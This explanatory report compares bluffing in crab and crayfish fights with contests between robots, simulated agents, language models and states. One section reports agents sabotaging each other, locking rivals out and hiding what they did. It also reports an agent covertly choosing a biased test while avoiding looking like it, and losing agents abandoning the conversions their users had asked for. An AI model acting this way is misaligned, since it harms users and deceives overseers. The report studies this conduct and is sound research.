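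The bluffers also avoided being tested. Only 2 of these 36 fights reached the flinging stage, compared with 17 of 73 between males with original claws, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Claws interlock more tightly when both males have the large one on the same side, which was the case in 63% of fights between males with original claws and 40% of fights where at least one male had a regrown claw.

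Muramatsu and Koga argue that males with original claws counter bluffing by picking opponents whose large claw is on the same side as their own, so that the claws will lock, and by persisting even when the opponent's claw is longer. In the most extreme case, a male with a 17 mm original claw drove off one with a regrown claw of nearly 25 mm, which fled just before their claws locked. But persistence against a longer claw doesn't show that a male suspects a bluff, because a male using self-assessment would also persist. The preference for same-sided opponents is harder to explain by self-assessment.

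The amount of bluffing could explain some of the difference between the two populations. If a burrow is worth 10 and a tester always beats a male with a regrown claw, testing at random is worthwhile only if an honest opponent inflicts a loss of less than 0.8 in the Australian population, or 2.6 in the Japanese one. Both limits are too high, because testers sometimes lose to regrown claws, but testing should still be worthwhile more often in Japan. The comparison is only suggestive, because the populations are different species and were studied with different methods.

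A better test would control a rival's claw and behaviour separately, as Tibbetts and Izzo did with wasps. A 2025 field experiment did this with a robotic fiddler crab, although it concerned courtship, not fighting. *Biomimetic robots reveal flexible adjustment of sexual signalling in a wild invertebrate* reports that males were more likely to stay above ground when the robot waved, especially if its claw was small. The males evidently respond to both claw size and movement, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would challenge a large-clawed rival that behaved weakly.

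### Crayfish that win without using their strength

Only a minority of claws are regrown in most of these crab populations, but misleading claws seem to be normal in male slender crayfish. In *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Slender Crayfish*, Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues (2007) measured the claw size and pinch strength of 32 males, then staged a tournament of ten-minute encounters. A male scored two points for winning a fight and one if his rival retreated without fighting. Males with larger claws scored higher, but pinch strength made no detectable difference.

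In ten fights between male crayfish of similar size, the winners had significantly stronger claws than the losers. But most contests end before a fight. Michael Angilletta told Live Science that the smaller animal usually backs away very quickly (*Crayfish Fake Out Attackers With Large, Weak Claws*). A strong male with small claws therefore loses contests he might have won by fighting.

Wilson and colleagues also found that claw muscle from males produced only about half as much force as the same cross-section of muscle from females. They take this as a sign that males put resources into large claws rather than good muscle. Claw size is an unreliable signal in males because males with claws of the same size differ in strength. Weak muscle alone would not mislead a rival, because if every male's claws were half as strong as they looked, the male with the larger claws would still be stronger.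 Bywater, Angilletta and Wilson reported in 2008 that claw size is a reliable guide to strength in females of this species.

A crustacean's strength is hard to see because its muscles are hidden inside its shell. A rival can find out only by touching it, and risks being pinched. This makes c high in the earlier calculation, so a large share of signals can be false before testing becomes worthwhile.

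### What limits bluffing

Being caught in a bluff seems to do a fiddler crab little immediate harm. Most males with regrown claws give up before the dangerous stage, so they lose the contest but probably keep the claw. On the earlier calculation, rivals would have to test nearly every claw to stop such a low-risk bluff from being worthwhile. The number of false claws is more likely limited by how often males lose their original ones, since no male can choose to regrow a strong claw. A newly moulted mantis shrimp, by contrast, can choose whether to threaten, and it may be badly hurt if a rival catches it bluffing.

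Where animals do have some choice, bluffing should be more common when rivals test less. *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012) reports Candice Bywater's finding, from her research at the University of Queensland, that more male fiddler crabs bluff when they are less likely to get caught. Crowding could affect this, because crabs in dense populations compete more. *Competition drives the reliability of signalling in the two-toned fiddler crab* compares claw size, claw strength and competition in ten Queensland populations to test for such a link.

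Crowding could also have the opposite effect, since crowded males may fight more and so lose more claws. *Body and Claw Size At Autotomy Affect the Morphology of Regenerated Claws* (McLain and Pratt, 2011) reports signs that regrown claws become more frequent in the sand fiddler crab as population density rises. Across the populations cited in *Building a dishonest signal*, an estimated 10% to 45% of males had regrown claws, but a high share may reflect frequent injuries as much as successful bluffing.

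A weak male may also stop bluffing and fight if the prize is valuable enough. In a third species, *Uca annulipes*, burrows are worth more in the mating period, when males also use them for breeding. *A farewell to arms*, by Callander, Bolton and colleagues, found that males with regrown claws fight harder during this period, apparently making up for some of their weakness with effort.

### When displays stop being informative

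A threat loses its effect as more animals use it to bluff. The University of Maryland's *Why give multiple signals?* calls this "signal erosion" and offers it as one reason a species might have several threat displays, since animals would gain by switching from a weakened threat to another.

Rivals can also fall back on physical contact. Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, modelled contests with three stages: display at a distance, low-risk contact and all-out fighting. A male moves to the next stage only if both rivals choose to. During the display, he judges his rival by a combination of body size B and signal S,

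perceived ability = (1 + S) × B.

Suppose a male's apparent fighting ability is B(1 + S), where B is his body size and S is the size of his signal. If the signal is a real weapon, this is also his actual ability. If it is a bluff, such as raised fur, his actual ability is just B, which contact reveals imperfectly. A bluffing male with a body size of 10 and a signal of 0.5 has an apparent ability of 15, while one with a body size of 9 and a signal of 0.8 has an apparent ability of 16.2, so the weaker male looks stronger until they touch. If both had a signal of 0.5, the bluffs would cancel out and the larger male would look stronger, as with fallow bucks, which all stretch their vocal tracts.

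False signals evolved to be largest when most contests ended at the display stage, because they are no use after that. As fights became more dangerous, males first grew less willing to make contact, then more willing. When losing a fight did little harm, contact always led to a fight, so any increase in harm made contact riskier. Once the harm was large enough, many males backed out after contact but before fighting, which made contact a fairly safe way to find out who was stronger.

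Males in this model judge displays with fixed accuracy, so they can't evolve to ignore a signal that has become unreliable. Dashtbali and colleagues expect that real animals would ignore a signal if it became very unreliable. But they point out that rivals may keep paying attention to a signal that is only weakly linked to strength if they have no better information. Blanchard's cricket frogs, for example, respond to the pitch of a rival's call even though it is only a rough guide to his fighting ability.

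Both outcomes occur in the yabby, an Australian relative of the slender crayfish. In both sexes, claws of the same size vary widely in strength. Males settle most of their contests by fighting, and those with stronger claws for their size tend to be more dominant. Females fight less, and their dominance depends on claw size but not on strength, so a female with large, weak claws can dominate a stronger rival that never fights her.

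## Contests between robots, simulated agents and language models

Artificial agents also compete for things only one of them can have, such as a narrow passage or control of a piece of software. Researchers have staged such contests since at least 2000. In most of them the rivals are copies of each other, so neither has more resource-holding potential (RHP), and something else has to determine which one wins.

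### Robots in blocked corridors

Two robots, each 50 cm wide, can't pass each other in an 80 cm doorway, and if neither gives way, both stop working. In 2000, Richard Vaughan and colleagues borrowed a solution from animal displays and tested it on simulated robots that carried loads between rooms. Zuluaga (2005), in *Rage Amongst the Machines*, describes their method and extends it. When two robots meet, each picks an aggression level, which determines how close it lets the other come. Both then reverse. If one tolerates a gap of half a metre and the other needs two metres, the first starts driving forward again once the gap reaches half a metre, while the second keeps backing away until there is room to pass.

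Vaughan's team tried setting the aggression level at random, by a fixed ranking of the robots, and by how much free space a robot could see. Under all three rules the robots completed more trips than robots without staged contests, but neither the fixed ranking nor the free-space rule beat the random one. The robots needed some way to decide which one went first, but in that building the choice had little effect on how many trips they completed.

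Zuluaga looked for a rule that would pick a better winner. A robot that has driven a long way down a corridor loses more by backing out, because it has to cover the same ground again. So Zuluaga made each robot's aggression rise with the time it had spent on its current trip. The table shows the average number of trips that six simulated robots completed in half-hour trials in an office like Vaughan's, and in hour-long trials in a larger office with longer narrow corridors.

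| How robots set their aggression | First office | Larger office |
|---|---|---|
| No contests | 28 | 25 |
| At random | 87 | 66 |
| By time spent on the trip | 80 | 113 |

In the first office, the new rule did slightly worse than chance. The narrow stretch was about halfway along the route, so robots that met there had similar aggression levels and took a long time to settle who would go first. In the larger office, the narrow stretches were off-centre and a robot that backed out lost more, so the choice of winner mattered.

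Zuluaga then based aggression only on the time a robot had spent inside a narrow stretch. In new trials in the first office, robots using this rule averaged 75 trips, compared with 66 for random aggression and 64 for the earlier rule. Zuluaga also tested the rule on two real robots that circled a small block in opposite directions. They had too little room for the reversing contest, so they used a "staring contest", in which both stopped and each waited for a time set by its aggression level before backing away. The robots completed more trips under this rule than with random waiting times, although Zuluaga ran only three trials of each.

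The staring contest is a war of attrition in which each robot's limit depends on how much it would lose by giving way. It involves no judgement of strength. The distance a robot has already covered counts because the robot would have to cover it again, so the rule is consistent with the principle that past losses are no reason to stay. The rule works because the robots serve one team. A robot programmed to maximise its own trips would always choose the highest aggression level, and if all the robots did so, their levels would no longer differ.

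Displays also take time. In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell weighed that time against the benefit of picking the right winner. They sent two small robots through a shared passage from opposite ends. The robots bumped, backed off and bumped again, and the one that had come further through the passage backed off less, so it tended to gain ground. These contests took longest when the robots met near the middle, just as animal contests often last longest between closely matched rivals. In longer passages the delays outweighed the benefit, and a fixed ranking did better. But under a fixed ranking, in some simulated layouts, the lower-ranked robot met its rival on every attempt and never got through, while the other finished more than 15 laps.

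One of Mitra and Shell's rules resembles the sequential assessment model (SAM). After a bump, a robot checks whether it has gained or lost ground, and retreats if it has lost. A single check predicted the eventual winner about 90% of the time, and further checks reduced the error. Like a stag in a pushing match, the robot doesn't have to assess its rival separately. This is the closest to mutual assessment of all the contests in this section, although the robots differ in how far they have travelled, not in how hard they can push.

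### Agents that show how determined they are

Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003), in *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*, tested whether it helps an agent to know how determined its rival is. Their simulated agents searched for food, reproduced when they had enough energy, and sometimes got in each other's way. In a contest, both agents repeatedly chose whether to fight on or retreat, until at least one retreated. Each agent displayed its fixed tendency to fight, a number between 0 and 1. "Asocial" agents fought on with that probability, whatever their rival displayed. "Social" agents fought on more often if their own tendency was higher than their rival's, and less often if it was lower.

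Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2004), in *The Role of Signaling Action Tendencies in Conflict Resolution*, give a formula for the adjustment. If an agent's tendency P is lower than its rival's display D, it becomes

P − (P/D)(D − P),

and if it is higher, it becomes P + ((1 − P)/P)(P − D). Two agents with tendencies of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore change them to 0.9 and 0.2, which makes it more likely that exactly one of them retreats.

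| Result of one round | Both ignore the display | Both adjust to it |
|---|---|---|
| Both fight on | 32% | 18% |
| Both retreat | 12% | 8% |
| Only one retreats | 56% | 74% |

The first result is the worst for the agents. In the 2004 version, winning was worth 270 units and each round in which both fought took 50 from each of them, so after six such rounds even the winner had a net loss.

In the 2003 experiment, Scheutz and Schermerhorn put 20 agents of each type in the same world and counted the survivors after about 30 generations. The averages over 40 runs work out to 31 social agents and 19 asocial ones, a smaller gap than the "nearly twice as many" in their text. When each type had a world to itself, about the same number survived. Reading displays helped agents compete with others that ignored them, but a population in which every agent read them was no larger than one in which none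 did. Scheutz and Schermerhorn suspected that a difference would have appeared in a more crowded world or with scarcer food.

The displays in this experiment revealed persistence, which early theorists expected animals to hide. They were honest by design, and agents could not evolve false ones because the simulation had no mutation. So the result shows that honest information about a rival's intentions is useful, but not what would keep it honest.

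In follow-up simulations, Scheutz again found that social agents did better than asocial ones, and that agents which adapted did better than agents which didn't (*The Utility of Adaptation vs. Signaling Action Tendencies*). Scheutz also reported, in *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, that a strategy that does badly in conflicts can still do well in overall survival if the agent also forages in the right way.

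Two decades later, *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) described agents that formed a ranking without any display. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In each episode, the software paired them at random, and each pair played one round of Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk–Dove. An agent could see only which opponent it faced. The possible rewards were the same for every agent, so the ranking can't reflect a difference in strength. It is a convention, like "owner stays, intruder leaves", except that it depends on individual identity. In the simulations by Hall and colleagues, by contrast, dominance usually went to the animal that won more fights.

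### Language models in games of war and bluffing

Language models can explain their choices and negotiate in words, and in 2026 researchers tested them in several games of conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which copies of one model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. A game ended when any agent attacked, or after ten periods. An agent did best by attacking a rival that did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while a rival attacked. Peace was better for both than a mutual attack. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played 20 games under each of four conditions.

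| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there were ten periods | 100% |

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduced conflict by letting the agents signal and reciprocate. For example, one copy of GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack one round ahead, so that neither had to fear a surprise. But the timing of the attacks doesn't fit Chupilkin's explanation well. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and nearly all attacks came in the first. Without messages, 51 of the 80 games ended in the first period, compared with 33 of 80 with messages, and that difference accounts for the whole reduction in conflict. Since the agents had not yet read anything from their rivals, they must have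 held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because the instructions for this condition were different.

Attack rates also varied widely between models. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games of unknown length, with or without messages, while 96% of GPT-5's games across all four conditions ended in an attack. GPT-5 Mini alone accounted for half of the reduction in attacks in games with messages.

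These games don't test whether agents can judge relative strength, because the agents are equally strong and know it. Their payoffs also differ from those in most animal contests. In Hawk–Dove, an animal that faces certain attack does better by leaving, whereas in Chupilkin's game an agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Even if one agent were weaker, it could not save itself by recognising this.

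Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, used a game closer to the threats of mantis shrimps. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also decides in advance how high a claim to challenge. A challenger gains 4 points by exposing a bluff and loses 2 by challenging an honest claim, while a bluffer loses 4 if caught. By the previous section's rule for testing threats, a challenge is worthwhile when more than 2/(4 + 2), or a third, of such claims are false.

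Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated a stable strategy in which a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. Exactly a third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are then false, so challenging and not challenging are equally good. As in Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons' model of threats, the players with the weakest hands bluff, and the very weakest pretend to be among the strongest.

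When the language models had a number low enough to make bluffing attractive (1 to 3), their bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%, depending on the model, while the stable rate is 67%. A fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted its choices at least as well as any game-theory model that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. These figures come from a corrected version. In the first version, the software had replaced many empty answers with fixed moves, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn several of its main findings.

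A model's bluffing rate can depend on how the experimenter words the rules. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time under three descriptions of the game. But GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, which used the word "bluff", and 65–67% under the two plainer ones. The plainer versions also displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently, so the word "bluff" may not have caused the difference. An agent that estimated GPT-4o-mini's honesty under one description could therefore misjudge it badly under another.

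Players in the game must judge whether a rival's claim is true, which is part of judging strength. But the game has no fight whose outcome a claim could predict. A player with a 6 beats a player with a 1 only by claiming more, and the player with the 1 can claim just as much.

### Three copies of one model and one codebase

The agents in the war and bluffing games could choose only from a short list of moves. Those in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had much more freedom. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked from separate computers on the same Python application. Each copy was told to convert the application to a different language, and at first none was told about the others. Only one conversion could end up in use. The researchers, who based the set-up on behaviour they had seen in real use, watched each episode for four hours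 and ran 120 episodes with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Their methods became more aggressive over time. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

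Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, removed the harmful code they had installed, apologised, and asked for a human to step in.

That 98% includes episodes in which force came first. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. It says the older models escalated mainly because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do. That seems plausible, but the models differ in many other ways too, and the experiment didn't separate the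 effects of those differences.

Force did not settle these conflicts the way fighting ability settles a fight between stags. The three copies had the same abilities, so before the conflict no agent had reason to think itself stronger. One agent's advantage became obvious only once it had locked the others out, and by then the agents had nothing left to assess. A convention could help here, as with evenly matched animals.

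In several episodes, agents running Mythos 5 created such a convention. They agreed to hold a tournament to compare how well the application performed in each language, and to let the winner take over the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, won. The agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded and gave up the conversions their users had asked for.

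In its written reasoning beforehand, the Rust agent called an objective test a constructive step and also noted that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off". It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

The tournament compared strengths in the sense that the agents measured something and the losers gave way. But a stag that loses a roaring contest learns something about how a fight would go, while the speed of a Rust program doesn't predict which of three identical agents would win if they kept sabotaging each other. A stag also can't choose roaring over some other test because he is good at it. The tournament decided the dispute only because the agents had agreed that it would, and one of them had shaped the terms.

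Whether the losers were right to accept depends on how much their users would have lost in a continued conflict. Suppose a finished conversion is worth 9 to each user. If the agents fight on until one wins, each has a one-in-three chance, worth 3 minus whatever its user loses during the fight. A fair draw would also be worth 3 to each, without those losses. A test that Rust has a 90% chance of winning is worth 8.1 to the Rust agent's user and only 0.45 to each of the others. The other two agents should first ask for a fairer test, but they should still accept this one rather than fight if each of their users would lose more than 2.55 in the fight.

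Even so, if all three users wanted the fastest possible application and disagreed only about how to get it, the tournament's speed test was a better way to choose than sabotage or a coin toss. But the agents didn't know whether the users wanted that. Each had an instruction to use a particular language, and a user may have good reasons other than speed for choosing one, such as what the company's engineers can maintain. The agents that asked a human to step in left the choice of language to the people it affected.

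Agents from different companies might also find it harder to agree than copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work exactly the same name. If an agent proposes a tournament to its own copies, they are likely to find the idea reasonable for the same reasons it did. But copies don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the copies all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

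## What carries over to states and to AI agents

States also fight over things that only one of them can have, such as a piece of territory, and the loser usually gives up long before being destroyed. If losing states use mutual assessment, wars should last longer when the loser is stronger and end sooner when the winner is stronger. Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, tested this prediction by applying the method for animal contests to 44 wars fought between 1823 and 2003, each between two states and with a clear winner.

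Briffa used five measures of each state's power in the year it entered the war. The main one was an index of the state's share of the world's military resources, based on population, troops, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. On all five measures, the more powerful state was more likely to win, so each is a reasonable stand-in for RHP. In the table, P is the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance.

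| Measure of power | Link between winner's power and length of war | Link between loser's power and length of war |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Positive (P = 0.015) | Positive (P = 0.02) |
| Military personnel | Positive (P = 0.005) | Positive (P = 0.03) |
| Total population | Positive (P = 0.01) | Positive but not significant (P = 0.06) |
| Urban population | None clear (P = 0.2) | Positive but not significant (P = 0.08) |
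| Energy use | None (P = 0.8) | None clear (P = 0.3) |

Mutual assessment predicts that wars will be shorter when the winner is more powerful, but Briffa found this on none of the measures. He concluded that losing states probably fight to their own limits. Such self-assessment predicts that a war's length will be more strongly linked to the loser's power than to the winner's, but the link with the winner's power was generally stronger. Briffa suggests that winners may prolong wars to punish the loser or get better terms. This is speculative, since the two links were almost equally strong on the combined index.

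The evidence against mutual assessment is also weaker than it looks. Some of the measures were correlated, so Briffa analysed the winner's and the loser's power separately. If strong states tend to fight other strong states, a link with the winner's power could partly reflect the loser's, as it did for the five animals with different limits. The sample leaves out stalemates, which may include many of the evenly matched wars that should last longest under the sequential assessment model (SAM). It also leaves out wars between coalitions. The index counts resources at the start of a war, so it doesn't measure skill, terrain or how much each side wants to win.

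The sample also contains only disputes that became wars, so it leaves out any state that recognised its weakness and gave way beforehand. Briffa's results would look much the same if states, like killifish, switched from mutual assessment to self-assessment once the fighting began.

### Why states that can negotiate still fight

Most animals in a contest can only stay or leave, but states can make a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they often fail to. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Each expects $50 − $20 = $30 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. In general, if state A would beat state B with probability p, and war would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both prefer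 any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

If both states are certain they would win, each expects $80 from war and no split can satisfy both. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but Fearon points out that each has reasons not to. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, and one that reveals its plans may lose the advantage they give it.

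Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more than Russia did about Japan's largely untested army. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to attack.

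One theory is that battles correct such mistakes, and that a war ends once both sides agree on who is stronger. This is close to the SAM, which Briffa's results don't support. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) raises another difficulty, which is that both sides usually know each other's abilities well after a few years of civil war, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Learning about a rival can even lead to war, as when Britain became more confident by 1939 that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. Powell argues that such wars often happen because the sides can't commit themselves to a settlement, even when they know enough to find one.

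### A lottery at the odds of winning

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better) could avoid these failures. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay in the same series, Clifton describes a settlement based on the predicted outcome of a fight. One agent discloses its strength to its rival, and the two work out the probability, p, that the first agent would win. They then hold a lottery that the first agent wins with probability p. In return for the disclosure, the rival commits not to do harm with any secrets it learns.

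The next table applies this to a prize worth 100, using the chances and losses from the discussion of when a weaker animal should leave.

| Rivals' chances of winning a fight | Loss to each from fighting | Expected gain from fighting | Expected gain from the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 40 | 5 and 15 | 45 and 55 |
| 30% and 70% | 40 | −10 and 30 | 30 and 70 |
| 45% and 55% | 60 | −15 and −5 | 45 and 55 |

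In every row, both rivals do better with the lottery than with a fight. But the stronger rival in the second row can do better still by refusing the lottery. The weaker one should then withdraw, because it expects to lose 10 by fighting, and the stronger one gets the full 100. The lottery is most useful in the first row, where the rivals are so closely matched that without it both should fight.

People sometimes agree to settle a dispute by lottery even when theory predicts that they won't. *When parity promotes peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) models two rivals who can toss a fair coin for a prize before any conflict begins. If fighting does little harm, a much stronger rival should refuse, since a 70% chance of winning a fight is worth more than a 50% chance of winning the toss. In the paper's experiment, the coin toss reduced conflict between similar rivals, as predicted,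 but also between very unequal ones.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, explain why the promise about secrets is needed. In their example, one country doesn't know whether another's army is weak or strong. It thinks the army is probably weak, so it offers little territory, and if the army is strong, war follows. The second country could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country could then launch a sneak attack that would be too risky if it had to guess the place. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out and has to fight.

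DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can avoid this kind of war if each can make its disclosures and actions depend on the others' commitments. Any outcome that wastes nothing can then be stable, as long as every agent gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it. They also describe programs that could do this by simulating one another. Each program discloses and cooperates if its simulations show the others doing the same. To keep the simulations from running forever, it occasionally cooperates without simulating the others. If it does so 1% of the time, a program that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

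The proof shows that peace is possible, not that agents will choose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough, or able to make the necessary commitments. Neither their joint work nor Clifton's own draws on research on animal contests, so the comparisons with animals below, and the judgements about which agents are better placed, are this report's inferences from the two literatures.

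### Withdrawal without a promise

When a weaker stag walks away, nobody has to enforce the result. He left because he expected to lose by fighting, and would still expect to lose if he came back. A lottery lacks this advantage because, as Clifton points out, the loser has no reason to concede unless something commits it to do so. Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which achieves little if the losing party can ignore the ruling and go to court.

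The problem is more serious when a fight would do less harm. In the first row of the table, whichever rival loses the draw still expects to gain 5 or 15 by fighting, so the lottery needs enforcement in the case where it is most useful. In the third row, both rivals expect to lose by fighting, so the loser of the draw should accept the result if it expects the winner to stand firm, just as an intruder gives way to an owner under a convention. Any coin would work in that case, and the rivals wouldn't need to know their chances of winning.

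AI agents could have means of enforcement that animals lack. Clifton suggests that AGIs might let rivals inspect copies of them to see what they have committed to, or jointly build a new system to carry out their agreement. When the prize is a piece of software, whoever controls access to it can already use a simpler method, which is to give the winner sole permission to change it. In Anthropic's tournaments, the losing agents conceded without any such enforcement, but they were copies of one model.

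Commitments can also cause fights. If two agents each commit in advance to fighting unless they get at least 60 of a prize worth 100, they will fight even though both would prefer an even split. Clifton calls these incompatible commitments, and says that better ways of making promises credible don't solve the problem. They may make it worse, because an agent whose threats are more credible has more reason to make them.

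A rapid change in strength also makes agreements harder to keep. In Powell's analysis, a state that is about to become weaker may fight now because its rival can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, a state that cares enough about the future should fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

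If war destroys 20% of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. An AI agent could gain that much from a new model or a large increase in computing power. A stag's strength also changes during the mating season, but when one stag gives way to another, the winner has made no promise that a later change could undermine.

AI agents that share a system with an outside controller are better placed than animals to settle disputes without fighting, because the controller can enforce the result. Independent agents have a harder time, because a lottery requires them to promise to accept its result, whereas withdrawing from a contest requires no promise.

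### Showing strength without using it up

Many ways of demonstrating strength, such as roaring, wear an animal down. Size is easier to show, but a weak animal may be worse off for showing it.

Two AI agents could demonstrate their strength by running simulated contests between their copies. After 100 contests, they could estimate each agent's chance of winning with a standard error of about five percentage points. After 10,000, the error would be about half a point. The originals would use only time and computing power, and would avoid the injuries an animal would suffer from fighting that often.

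The estimate is useful only if the simulation resembles the real dispute, in which a person might step in or an agent might get extra computing power. Clifton also warns that running simulations of a complex AI civilisation, which would take a lot of resources, might be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight.

Some kinds of strength disappear once a rival knows about them. An agent might expect to win because it has found a flaw in its rival's software, but if it reveals the flaw, the rival can fix it. Japan had a similar problem in 1904, since warning Russia of an attack could have spoiled it. A promise not to exploit secrets would also have to stop the rival from fixing the flaw before the lottery.

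DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a protocol that could help. The agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on anything outside. The copies report only the decisions that the agents' commitments produce. If a copy tries to send out information that the other agent refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The agents don't need a mediator, but they have to trust the box.

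In some cases agents would disclose their strength without any special protocol. Clifton describes an argument for this, called unravelling. The strongest agents prove their strength because weaker rivals will then give way. The next strongest then have a reason to do the same, since staying silent would now make them look weaker than they are, and so on. The argument fails when proof of strength also exposes a weak point, or when an agent can't prove its strength.

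AI agents could be much better placed than animals to assess one another, but only if they have the right tools. Clifton thinks early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build more transparent successors. Making themselves more transparent might also slow them down and leave them at a disadvantage.

### Tests that a rival can game

A toad's size limits how deeply it can croak, and a rival can expose a crayfish's weak claws by fighting. An AI agent that describes its strength in words has no such physical limit. In a version of Fearon's bargaining model, a state announces what it would fight for before its rival decides how much to take. If announcements carry no penalty, every state makes the announcement that leads its rival to take the least, so the rival learns nothing from it.

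This is compatible with Enquist's model, in which signals that take no effort can be honest because a bluffer risks an immediate attack. In Fearon's model, a false claim of strength never makes the rival more dangerous. AI agents could therefore make their claims more credible by checking some of them and agreeing on a penalty for false ones.

A direct test is better than a claim, but an agent could still manipulate it, for example by cooperating in a simulation and cheating in the real dispute. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this by giving their programs no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are. They also acknowledge that an agent may find it hard to prove that the code it has shared is the code that controls its behaviour.

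The commitments of today's AI models may be hidden in the numerical settings of a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately developed agents could read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents' ways of making commitments may be incompatible.

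Agents can also choose the test, as the Rust agent did when it looked for measures that favoured its own language. Clifton's lottery is harder to bias in this way, because the test has to predict the outcome of a fight. But tying the test to fighting gives agents a reason to become better at it. For a prize worth 100, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% is worth 10, so an agent should be willing to spend up to 10 on the improvement. If its rival does the same, the odds return to 50% and both have wasted what they spent. The lottery does not prevent this kind of waste, which can also occur when animals grow larger antlers.

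Current AI agents meet this condition less well than most animals do. An agent's words are easier to fake than an animal's body, and a rival may not be able to tell whether a test shows how the agent would really fight.

### Dividing the prize

Few prizes in animal contests can be divided. Two male dung flies can't each have part of a female, and neither can offer the other something in return for leaving. In models, animals that meet repeatedly can take turns or share, but only under narrow conditions.

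States have more options. Fearon notes that they can add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When a prize is indivisible, rivals can draw lots, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. The obstacle to such arrangements is often political. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates for the Spanish throne could in theory have alternated as king, but the public would not have tolerated it. Powell argues that indivisibility never explains a war by itself, because if both sides can commit to the result, a lottery with the same odds as the war always gives them more than fighting does.

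AI agents have the clearest advantage here. Two agents that want the same processor can take turns within a second, and two that want to change the same program can work on separate copies and let someone choose between them later. They can also trade computing time or help with each other's tasks. The agents in Anthropic's experiment could not all succeed, but they could have drawn lots. However, an agent can trade only what its user has authorised, and one that is allowed to accept only a complete conversion to Go has nothing to bargain with.

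### What the loser has left

An animal with no future has no reason to withdraw from a fight, but most animals and most states have a future to protect. Briffa notes that a defeated state usually survives, although it may lose territory or have to accept a different government. When a state's survival is at stake, Briffa expects it to fight harder, as animals do over a very valuable prize.

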